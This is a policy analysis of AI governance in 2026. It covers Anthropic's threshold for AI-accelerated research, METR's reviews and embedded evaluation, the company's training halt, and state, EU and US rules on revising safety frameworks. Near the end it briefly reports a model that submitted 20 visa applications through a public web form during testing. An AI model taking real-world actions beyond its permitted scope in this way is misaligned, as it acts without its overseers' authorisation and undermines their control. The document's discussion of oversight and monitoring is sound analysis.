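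Anthropic called the April rewording a clarification. Readers had pointed out that "doubling the rate of progress" could mean doubling researchers' productivity, and the company said it had meant the growth of AI's overall capabilities. The choice matters because productivity may have doubled first. Anthropic had reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, used that figure to estimate how much AI coding tools had increased a researcher's output. If the new code was as good and concise as the old, every standard economic model Kwa tried implied that output had more than doubled. Others at METR disagreed. But under the reading that Anthropic ruled out in April, there would have been a serious argument by the summer that the company had already crossed the threshold.

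The two measures can differ because a team that writes experiments twice as fast may still have to wait for chips to run them.

In July, Anthropic changed what it would count as normal progress. It now compares its current pace both with the pace it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest sustained pace it has seen without that help. Suppose a capability score rose by an average of 10 points a year between 2018 and 2024, but by 15 a year in its best sustained stretch. A company gaining 25 points a year would have more than doubled the average pace but not doubled the fastest one. On this point, the threshold is at least as high as it was in February, and probably higher. The reason for the change is that a burst of progress that AI did not cause should not trigger the threshold.

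Anthropic sets two further conditions for counting a doubling. AI, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of it, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. The new wording took effect on 8 July, one week before the date on which the company's next Risk Report would assess its models.

### 1.97

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's first Risk Report, published in February. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but thought the report did not establish this. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before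 automating all of it. It accepted the conclusion largely because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic was expected to correct the public report, and METR published a second version of its review to cover the changes.

In its August Risk Report, Anthropic told the public that its leading indicators, the measures meant to give early warning, pointed to a speed-up "by less than a factor of 2". It was fairly confident that something other than AI had caused the faster progress of 2025, but it believed its models had since become a key factor in keeping up the pace.

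METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic sounded less certain. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this figure was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2".

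The public statement was true, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean that Anthropic was well below its threshold. Nobody can measure the pace of AI research to within 0.03, so a result of 1.97 does not show that a company is below 2.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it "plausible" that the company had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers, at METR as well as at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it had not, so METR was not accusing Anthropic of getting the answer wrong. People who saw the same private evidence held similar views, and disagreed mainly over how to describe a close call to everyone else.

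Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of such reports, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* he admitted he had been wrong, because Anthropic's August report disclosed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that the company could have kept to itself.

### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR published its review of the August report on 5 November, together with a much larger study of its own. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the terms. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave the evaluators free access to its models, which they used mostly to analyse the data.

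METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The result depends heavily on the method, and other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from every developer, and offered two possible explanations. The figures for Anthropic's earlier progress may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up. Or Anthropic may tune its models to tests less than other developers do, in which case its own models are the better guide.

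From all its evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the pace did double and AI accounted for that share of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate. The table compares METR's findings with the July test.

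| Condition in the July test | METR's finding in November |
|---|---|
| The pace has doubled | About 2, with wide uncertainty |
| AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part | Perhaps 80% of the acceleration |
| The trend seems likely to bring more acceleration | No bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent it |

The last finding comes from Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A day after METR published its study, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but was writing independently, and had not worked on the study or seen the unredacted version.

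Cotra's conclusion is a fair reading of METR's central estimate, but someone more cautious about declaring the threshold crossed could accept all the same numbers and disagree. The threshold is a factor of 2, and an estimate of 1.9 could be judged to fall on either side of it, depending on who bears the burden of proof.

| Rule for deciding | Verdict on an estimate of 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
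|---|---|
| Crossed if the best estimate is at least 2 | Not crossed |
| Crossed if the whole interval is above 2 | Not crossed |
| Crossed unless the interval rules out 2 | Crossed |

Better access might narrow the interval, but it can't settle which of these rules to use. If Anthropic wanted an early warning, the third would suit it best. The first could leave the company undecided until it was as likely as not to have crossed the threshold, and the second could leave it undecided for even longer. A developer that doesn't commit to a rule beforehand can pick one after seeing the estimate.

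In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could reveal that material had been redacted and whether its findings relied on it, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

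Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions, since publishing instructions for faster AI research could add to the dangers being studied. But the secrecy also protects the company's lead, and readers cannot tell which purpose a given redaction serves. They also cannot redo METR's reasoning. METR described much of the hidden evidence as open to several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have read it differently.

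### What Anthropic told investors

While METR was finishing its work, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. It filed a prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator, and then amended it. Zinner compared the versions.

| Date | Document | Anthropic's position on acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Original prospectus | It might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards |
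| 2 November | First amendment | It had in the past failed to identify one until afterwards, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | It did not consider that this model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | It had determined that it had met the threshold |

A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks. The last two statements don't contradict each other, because they are about different things. On 9 November, Anthropic was judging one model, which it also thought was not close to replacing all its researchers. On 10 November, it was judging the company's direction, based on the models it expected to build and how fast it was advancing in general, not on what its existing models had shown. The July wording allows this, because Anthropic can cross the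 threshold by *expecting* a doubling.

It makes sense for a warning to rely on expectations, because a model's high test scores come only after the research behind them is over. A company that waited for the scores to prove a doubling would learn of it too late to prepare.

But expectations are also the hardest evidence for an outsider to check. METR could examine an acceleration that had already appeared in Anthropic's data. Anthropic would not let METR publish some information, including forecasts for future models. Nor did it say in the filing which models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when. Outsiders therefore learned that Anthropic had crossed its threshold, but could not check that judgement from the announcement.

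Anthropic also made the announcement in an odd place. Zinner found no separate notice in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, where the company says it logs changes and developments. On the day of the second amendment, the newest item among Anthropic's *Announcements* was the start of its investor roadshow, the meetings where a company presents its shares to potential buyers.

Investors may have got the news first because they had the strongest claim to it. Under US law, they can sue over material misstatements in a registration statement, and nobody has a similar right under the Responsible Scaling Policy. The threat of a lawsuit gives a company good reason to be frank about its risks. However, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the usual notice that no regulator has ruled on its accuracy or adequacy.

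The declaration is evidence, but not proof, that a company will admit to crossing a threshold even when doing so harms its interests. Faster research is a danger to the public but also a selling point. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the original prospectus as presenting AI that improves AI as the core of the business plan, without which Anthropic would lose to its rivals. Investors could therefore take "we have met this threshold" as a warning or as good news. The declaration also triggered no automatic halt, so it did the company much less harm than it might have done under the old policy.

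### The halt of 30 November

Anthropic's shares began trading later that month. On 30 November, Amodei announced in an essay that the company had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Eadicicco reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up.

The delay was meant to give Anthropic time to improve the model's alignment and make its weights harder to steal. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company might extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

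Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before developers use a significantly more powerful model this way. Anthropic's trial wait is a small but direct response to the danger behind the threshold, because it slows the loop in which each model helps build the next.

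The policy almost certainly did not require any of these steps, which Amodei described as "voluntary and unilateral". Crossing the threshold committed Anthropic to work on its Roadmap goals, but the policy includes no general duty to halt. The goals include what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it records all critical AI development and uses AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems.

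The separate duty to delay depends on rivals and applies only to a highly capable model. It isn't clear that Anthropic had such a model, since it had just judged that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold. Even if it did, the clearest case for a delay is when a company has a significant lead over everyone else. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". A company in such a close race would find it hard to show a significant lead. The policy did, however, expressly permit a pause, under a provision Anthropic had added in April.

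The halt is therefore better evidence about Anthropic's present leaders than about its policy. It is also evidence against the view that the company would never slow down alone. The six-week delay went further than Mowshowitz had expected a month earlier, when he concluded from the prospectus that embedded evaluators were the only part of Amodei's plan for slowing AI that Anthropic would carry out by itself.

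It also weakens one of the arguments for version 3.0. Anthropic had argued that a careful developer who paused alone would lose its influence on the others. Amodei now added in a footnote that a company that is not in the lead can still somewhat improve its competitors' practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, cited this admission to argue that Anthropic could set an example without racing for first place. Investors did not seem alarmed either, as Nolan reported that the shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and other news may have moved the price, but the rise does not support the idea that shareholders will always punish a delay.

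### What a reviewer needs

Nobody outside Anthropic would have known that "less than a factor of 2" meant 1.97 if METR had not seen the private report. Access also let METR notice a miscounted survey answer in the February report, a small error that readers of the public text were unlikely to find.

Delay is a weakness of reviewing finished reports. METR's verdict on the models of 15 July appeared on 5 November, just over sixteen weeks later. On METR's own trend, AI time horizons double in about that time. Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within a company with access like an employee's, might do better because they can watch decisions being made and ask about evidence that nobody has put in a report. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting them, and the company has since begun working with some. METR's eleven-week stay gave it similar access.

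| What the reviewer needs | Reviewer of a Risk Report | Embedded evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Access | An almost unredacted report, plus whatever else Anthropic shares | Access like an employee's, while the work is going on |
| Freedom to publish | In METR's case, subject to redaction by Anthropic | Depends on the agreement with Anthropic |
| Independent selection | Anthropic chooses and the Long-Term Benefit Trust approves | Anthropic admits evaluators voluntarily |
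| Independent funding | METR accepted no payment, but did accept free use of models | Depends on the agreement with Anthropic |
| A decision that depends on the result | No automatic effect on training or release | No automatic effect under a voluntary scheme |

Embedding evaluators in a company lets them gather more evidence but may make it harder to publish, because the more they see, the more of it will be confidential. METR got far more evidence from its long stay than it could have got from a report, but had to withhold most of the best of it. One remedy would be to let a government agency, or one of the verification bodies that some lawmakers want to create, read the full version. Another would be to have someone other than the company decide which redactions are justified.

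A subtler problem is that companies choose their evaluators, and an evaluator might soften its criticism to be invited back. METR's experience suggests otherwise, since it called the evidence in the February report inadequate and received much deeper access three months later. But Anthropic could have denied that access, and an evaluator can't know in advance how it will respond to criticism. The field is also small. METR has worked on pilot risk assessments with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and all five have given it access and free use of models. None of this shows bias, but a second evaluator with a different history would make the results easier to trust.

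The Trust's power to approve reviewers gives their independence some protection, because its trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company and it can elect a majority of the board. But the Trust's own independence is limited. The founders hold a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters, and Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing them and the employees together to overrule the Trust.

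The largest gap is in the last row of the table. METR found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold in July, but the finding created no duty. It may still have influenced Anthropic, which read METR's study before publication to redact it and declared the threshold met five days after the study came out. But Anthropic had already told investors on 2 November that this might be imminent, so it may have reached the same conclusion anyway.

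Anthropic could close the gap by promising to treat a threshold as crossed whenever an approved reviewer finds a crossing plausible, until the company can show otherwise. Under that rule, Anthropic would have had to act on METR's judgement without waiting to reach its own. This would have changed little in this case, because crossing the threshold now requires Anthropic to do very little beyond what it was already doing.

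## What must a company do under the law when it changes its framework?

Since 1 January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and give reasons when they change it. New York will require the same from 1 January 2027. The European Union's rules on changes go further, but they are in a code that companies can choose not to sign. None of the three requires a company to get permission before loosening a safeguard.

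### Thirty days to give a reason

California's duty falls on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires such a company to:

- publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and updates to the framework itself;
- comply with that framework;
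- review it at least once a year and update it "as appropriate";
- publish any "material modification", with a justification, within 30 days.

If a company breaks its framework, fails to publish a required document or makes a false statement about its compliance, only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation, depending on the severity. Even for the smallest company covered, that maximum is about 0.2% of a year's revenue.

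The law does not define "material modification", as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes. The company therefore first decides whether a change is material, and only the Attorney General can challenge that decision in court. A company could call an edit like Anthropic's 2025 change on insiders immaterial because it is one footnote, or material because it changes which thieves the company must guard against. If the company decides the edit is immaterial, it must still publish the framework it follows, but it does not have to give a reason for the change.

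The law also doesn't specify what counts as an acceptable reason for a change. According to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose, and only requires them to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A company could meet its duty to explain a change by writing that a safeguard had cost too much, and it could give that explanation up to 30 days after making the change.

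The ban on false statements strengthens the duty. If a company dropped a safeguard to save money but told the public that new research had made it unnecessary, it would risk a penalty, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. An employee might tell the Attorney General the real reason, because the law protects staff who manage the most serious safety risks if they report a violation. The company may redact trade secrets and security details from its published justification, but it must describe what it removed, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

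SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its framework but not for weakening it beforehand. If Anthropic's policy had been a framework under SB 53 in 2024, finishing a round of tests three days late would have been a violation, though perhaps too slight for anyone to pursue. To then double the interval between rounds, Anthropic would only have had to publish a reason. The law therefore gives a company that expects to miss a deadline an incentive to extend it first.

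### New York adds an office

New York's Governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's rule on modifications almost word for word. It requires the same yearly review, sets the same 30-day deadline, and also leaves "material" undefined.

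The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The original limits were $10 million and $30 million, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

Unlike California, New York is creating an office within its Department of Financial Services to run the law. The office can make rules, and the Act specifically allows it to consider requiring companies to send it their frameworks. Each revision would then go to at least one reader with a duty to the public. Until the office makes such a rule, a company can loosen a safeguard without notifying the office. The Act does require an up-to-date statement of each large developer's addresses, owners and contacts, so a company would probably have to notify the office if it moved its headquarters.

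The office can also refuse one narrow kind of change, a new schedule for risk summaries. Both states require large developers to submit summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. In California a company can choose another reasonable schedule and inform the state, but in New York the office has to agree to it.

### Five business days in Brussels

The EU's AI Act is binding law, and the Code of Practice is a voluntary way for a company to show that it complies. The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. A signatory can withdraw at any time, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, but would then have to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

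The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets rules for every update to a framework, material or not. The company must log how and why it changed the text. Within five business days of confirming the update, it must give an unredacted copy of the updated framework to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

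A signatory must also reassess its framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework is no longer adequate or that the company is failing to follow it. The Code's examples of such grounds include a safeguard that has become less effective, a model with new capabilities, and a serious incident or near miss. An incident involving another company's similar model could also require a reassessment. The reassessment must consider the models the company expects to have over the next 12 months and record each failure to follow the framework, with the reason. In California, the company describes its own criteria for updating its framework, if it has any.

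The company also gives the AI Office a Model Report for each model, which explains why the risks are acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would make that explanation no longer hold. If one of those conditions occurs, the company must update the report. Even if none occurs, it must update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. The company therefore commits in advance to reconsidering its explanation, and the regulator has a record of the conditions that require it to do so.

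The Code does not require the AI Office to approve a revised framework. But it requires each framework to be "at least state-of-the-art", so officials can object that a loosened one falls short. That objection would be harder to make if the leading developers all dropped the same safeguard. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, so even a company that documents every change to its framework could be in breach.

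The public may see less than the regulator does. Signatories to the *Code of Practice* commit to publishing only summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, and only "as necessary" (Zacherl, 2025, unofficial edition).

| | California | New York | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes covered | Material ones | Material ones | All |
| Who must receive the new text | The public | The public, and the new office if it makes a rule | The AI Office |
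| Deadline | 30 days | 30 days | 5 business days |
| Next reassessment | Within a year | Within a year | Within 12 months, or sooner if there are grounds for doubt |
| Grounds for official objection | Breach of the framework, missing documents or false statements | The same | Also that the framework is no longer state of the art |

These powers are new, and New York's Attorney General cannot use the amended Act until January. California officials have already said that OpenAI's Hugging Face breach did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident, but this gives little guidance on how the state would treat a company that changed its framework without saying so, or gave a misleading reason for the change.

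### One document for the law and another for ambition

OpenAI and Anthropic each keep a compliance document in addition to their voluntary policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that "this FGF is our Frontier AI Framework" for the purposes of California's SB 53. It is also the public summary of the framework OpenAI maintains under the EU Code. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect, and said that much of it had evolved from practices the company had followed for years.

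If these are the only documents that count under SB 53, the duty to justify changes does not apply to the Preparedness Framework or the Responsible Scaling Policy. In February 2026, when the law had been in force for almost two months, Anthropic rewrote the Responsible Scaling Policy and withdrew its promise to pause. On this reading, the law did not require the company to give a reason, and no regulator could have penalised it for giving none. Anthropic gave its reasons anyway, and its own rules require it to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, which is sooner than the law requires.

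OpenAI's two documents show what a company can leave out of the enforceable text. The Frontier Governance Framework includes the Preparedness Framework's thresholds for biological weapons, almost unchanged, and a promise not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. It omits the Preparedness Framework's express promise to halt *development* of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI could therefore remove that promise without changing its legal document.

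The compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework, is stricter than the Preparedness Framework in at least one respect. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks, whereas OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and prefers to monitor use after release. Even so, the law seems to have led the company to cover a risk it had chosen to drop.

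California's law does apply to the voluntary policies in one way, because its ban on false statements covers anything a developer says, in any document, about how it manages catastrophic risk. If a company claimed to follow its voluntary policy while breaking it, the Attorney General could sue. The ban does not stop a company from loosening the policy, however, because openly withdrawing a promise is not a false statement.

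The Attorney General could also argue that the voluntary policy is itself part of the legal framework. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which describes both companies' voluntary policies well. OpenAI strengthens this argument by writing that its two documents "together describe" its practices and by calling the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The law's wording could also support the company, which could reply that the law requires only one framework, that it has published one covering all ten subjects, and that it never offered the other document as a legal commitment.

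Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 may have led some readers to expect its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy to become enforceable. Anthropic wrote that developers would "be publicly accountable for the commitments made in their frameworks or face monetary penalties". It gave its own policy as an example of the practices the law would formalise.

There are good reasons for having two documents. OpenAI points out that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently from the law, and applies regardless of how much computing power was used to train a model. So it can cover a dangerous model that the law misses. Companies may also be more candid in a document that carries no penalties. A company that could be fined for every missed goal would set easier goals, and might be slower to admit a lapse. Williams and Freund similarly thought Anthropic's revision was better than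 keeping commitments the company would not follow in practice.

But this is an argument against fining companies for missing ambitious goals, and it does not justify letting them change those goals without giving a reason. Legislators could apply the 30-day rule to every safety policy a large developer publishes, while limiting fines for breach to the compliance document. This would do little to make companies that already publish a change log less candid. Current law protects some useful openness by separating the compliance document from other safety policies, but it also leaves no clear legal penalty for breaking promises such as OpenAI's commitment to halt.

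### Auditors that nobody has to hire

A new California law, SB 813, could provide outside judges of a company's safeguards. The Governor signed it on 9 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. A state agency will designate "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Alongside SB 813, the Governor signed a bill that creates a state registry of AI auditors, CIO Dive reported.

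GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the final text, which requires the agency to publish its criteria for choosing auditors and develop procedures for suspending them by 1 January 2028. The agency must consider whether a company controls the auditor that assesses it. The auditor may accept payment from that company at market rates, but not on terms that depend on the result. That rule removes one reason for an auditor to soften its findings, but the company still chooses which auditor to hire.

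A company can also choose not to hire an auditor, since the law expressly does not make an audit a condition of developing or releasing a model. Auditors must report each year on their own methods and funding, but the law does not require them to publish what they found at a particular company. The audits it defines concern controls necessary for compliance with state law, so an auditor might check the compliance framework without reading the company's voluntary policy.

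Earlier drafts of the law gave companies a stronger reason to take part. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes a version that would have presumed a developer sued for harm had taken reasonable care if an approved body had certified its model. Under the final law, a court may treat an audit as relevant evidence but not as conclusive. Legislators also removed a proposed AI safety commission and a plan for the state to develop minimum standards. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed those cuts in August but still called a California-only scheme "premature".

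### A four-week test cut to one

Suppose a developer promises in its legal framework that outsiders will spend four weeks trying to bypass its biological-weapons filter before each release. On 1 March 2027, the board cuts this to one week because the test delayed the last model. The developer releases its next model on 10 March, after a one-week test.

In California, the company has until 31 March to publish the new framework and its reason for the change. A reason such as "The test delayed our last release" is enough. By 10 March it must publish a transparency report on the new model. The report has to summarise how far outside evaluators were involved, so a careful reader might spot the change early. The law does not specify which version of the framework binds the company in the meantime. If the Attorney General treated the published four-week promise as still in force, the release would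 be a violation. A cautious company would therefore publish the change before the release.

New York's deadline is the same. If the state's office has by then required companies to submit their frameworks, it will also receive the revised version, but the Act does not let it restore the old one.

If the company has signed the EU Code, it must give the AI Office the full text and its reason by Monday 8 March, two days before the release, and should normally provide the Model Report by 10 March. Its reason would look weak under the Code, because a delayed release does not affect whether the risk is acceptable. The company would have to argue that one week is long enough to find serious flaws in the filter. The company does not have to wait for an answer, but the Commission could demand more information or, in a serious case, recall the model.

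Suppose the company had promised the four-week test only in its voluntary policy. It could shorten the test without meeting these deadlines for changing a framework, unless a court accepted that the policy was part of its legal framework. In California and New York, it would mainly have to avoid claiming that it still ran the longer test. The AI Office would have a good chance of finding out about the change, because a Model Report must describe the access and resources that outside evaluators had, whichever document promised them.

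## How do governments revise their own AI rules?

Public rules also go out of date, and governments can loosen theirs just as companies can. In Europe and California, officials who want to change a rule must consult others and work through elected bodies. In Washington during 2026, officials changed course within days and often gave no public reasons.

### A number the Commission can change

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has such risk if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. The Act requires the European Commission to amend this number as technology changes, using a delegated act, which is a rule the Commission writes under a power that the EU's legislators have given it.

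The legislators kept several checks on the Commission's power to make changes. The Commission must first consult experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. An objection from either stops the change. Either can also take the power back at any time.

On METR's trend, AI time horizons would grow between 1.8 and 3.2 times during the objection period alone. But the Commission can move faster against a single model. It can designate a model below the threshold as systemic because of its abilities or number of users, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. Six months after the designation, the developer can ask the Commission to reconsider if there are new reasons. More efficient training therefore does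 not automatically take a dangerous model outside the European rules, whereas it seems to have done so in California.

California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions in the state's AI rules every year, and must take account of the views of academics, industry and open-source developers. Only the Legislature can change the definitions, by passing another law, so an outdated one could survive several reviews. The advantage is that nobody can loosen a definition without a public vote in the Legislature.

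The EU's broader reviews are slower. The Commission checks the Act's lists of banned practices and high-risk uses every year, but its first full report on the Act is not due until August 2029. The Code of Practice is easier to change because it is not law. The Act calls for the AI Office to encourage reviews of the Code but sets no date for them, and a company that disliked a new version could decline to sign it.

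### Sixteen more months for high-risk systems

Delegated acts can change only what the legislators chose to delegate. They had not delegated the power to change the Act's deadlines, so in November 2025, when the Commission wanted to move the deadlines for high-risk systems, it had to propose a new law, part of a package known as the digital omnibus. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. The Commission's main reason for moving the deadlines was that the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready.

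The Commission proposed that the duties start some months after it confirmed that the standards were available, with a final date in case it never did. Parliament and the Council removed the Commission's discretion by fixing the dates. Most high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

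The omnibus loosened the rules, and companies that had prepared on time gained nothing from it. But the Commission had to give its reasons in public, and the legislators refused to let it decide when the duties would begin. They had about eight months to act before the old deadline would have taken effect. The omnibus did not change the timetable for general-purpose models.

### Nineteen days in June

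On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the US government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create any compulsory licensing, as the Al Habtoor Research Centre, a think tank, notes. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone until 1 July.

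Bailey (2026), in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, wrote on 13 July that the government had not officially explained why it imposed or lifted the restrictions. Anonymous officials pointed to Amazon's discovery of a way around Fable's safeguards. But according to Bailey, weaker models that had been public since October 2025 had the same vulnerability. In *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, Transformer suspected a political motive, because the administration had been feuding with Anthropic over limits on military uses of Claude. Without an official reason, outsiders could not test either explanation.

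The order did show how fast a government can act. If Fable had posed a grave danger, waiting months for a delegated act would have been reckless. Anthropic itself had argued that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, though not in this way. But the order's speed doesn't excuse the administration's silence afterward. By the time Bailey wrote, that silence had lasted 31 days, one day longer than California gives a company to justify a change to its framework.

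OpenAI was next, confirming on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. It objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The same day, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the supposedly voluntary scheme a de facto licensing regime. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* later reached the same conclusion. The Foundation leans right and the Center leans left, so the criticism was not simply partisan.

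An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the courts would quickly stop any compulsory permit scheme that had no basis in statute. That may be true of a formal scheme, but a developer that depends on the government's goodwill may prefer to comply with an informal request, in which case no court would review the request.

### The secret framework

The executive order also called for a voluntary framework for testing new models. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House met its 1 August deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. In mid-October, Conner (2026) still could not establish in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered.

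Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government withheld them despite a September agreement with the group. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes a letter of 30 October in which the government listed 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and claimed exemptions for all of them. One is the seven-page framework itself, dated 31 July, and 28 are messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could use a model before its release.

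The earliest of those messages dates from 25 June, so the government was already clearing partners five weeks before it finished the framework. It says the names come from companies' confidential customer lists, which is a plausible reason to withhold the messages. It is less clear why the public may not read any of the framework. The administration could rewrite all seven pages to be stricter or looser without the public knowing.

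In October, the administration went beyond voluntary measures. Anthropic had told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form during testing, a kind of incident that California's law had failed to cover. A day later, the White House's AI task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, told all AI companies that they must disclose and fix such incidents. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) relays an Axios report that the task force called this a national security obligation but specified no penalties or means of enforcement.

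### A pact with no penalties

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control it asks for:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and stop it from breaking into other systems;
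- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them as well;
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump described it as "morally binding" and Amodei called it only "a start". The accord adds an independent auditor, who reports to the company's own board, but no public body that can impose consequences. It mentions possible laws or regulations but doesn't commit anyone to writing them.

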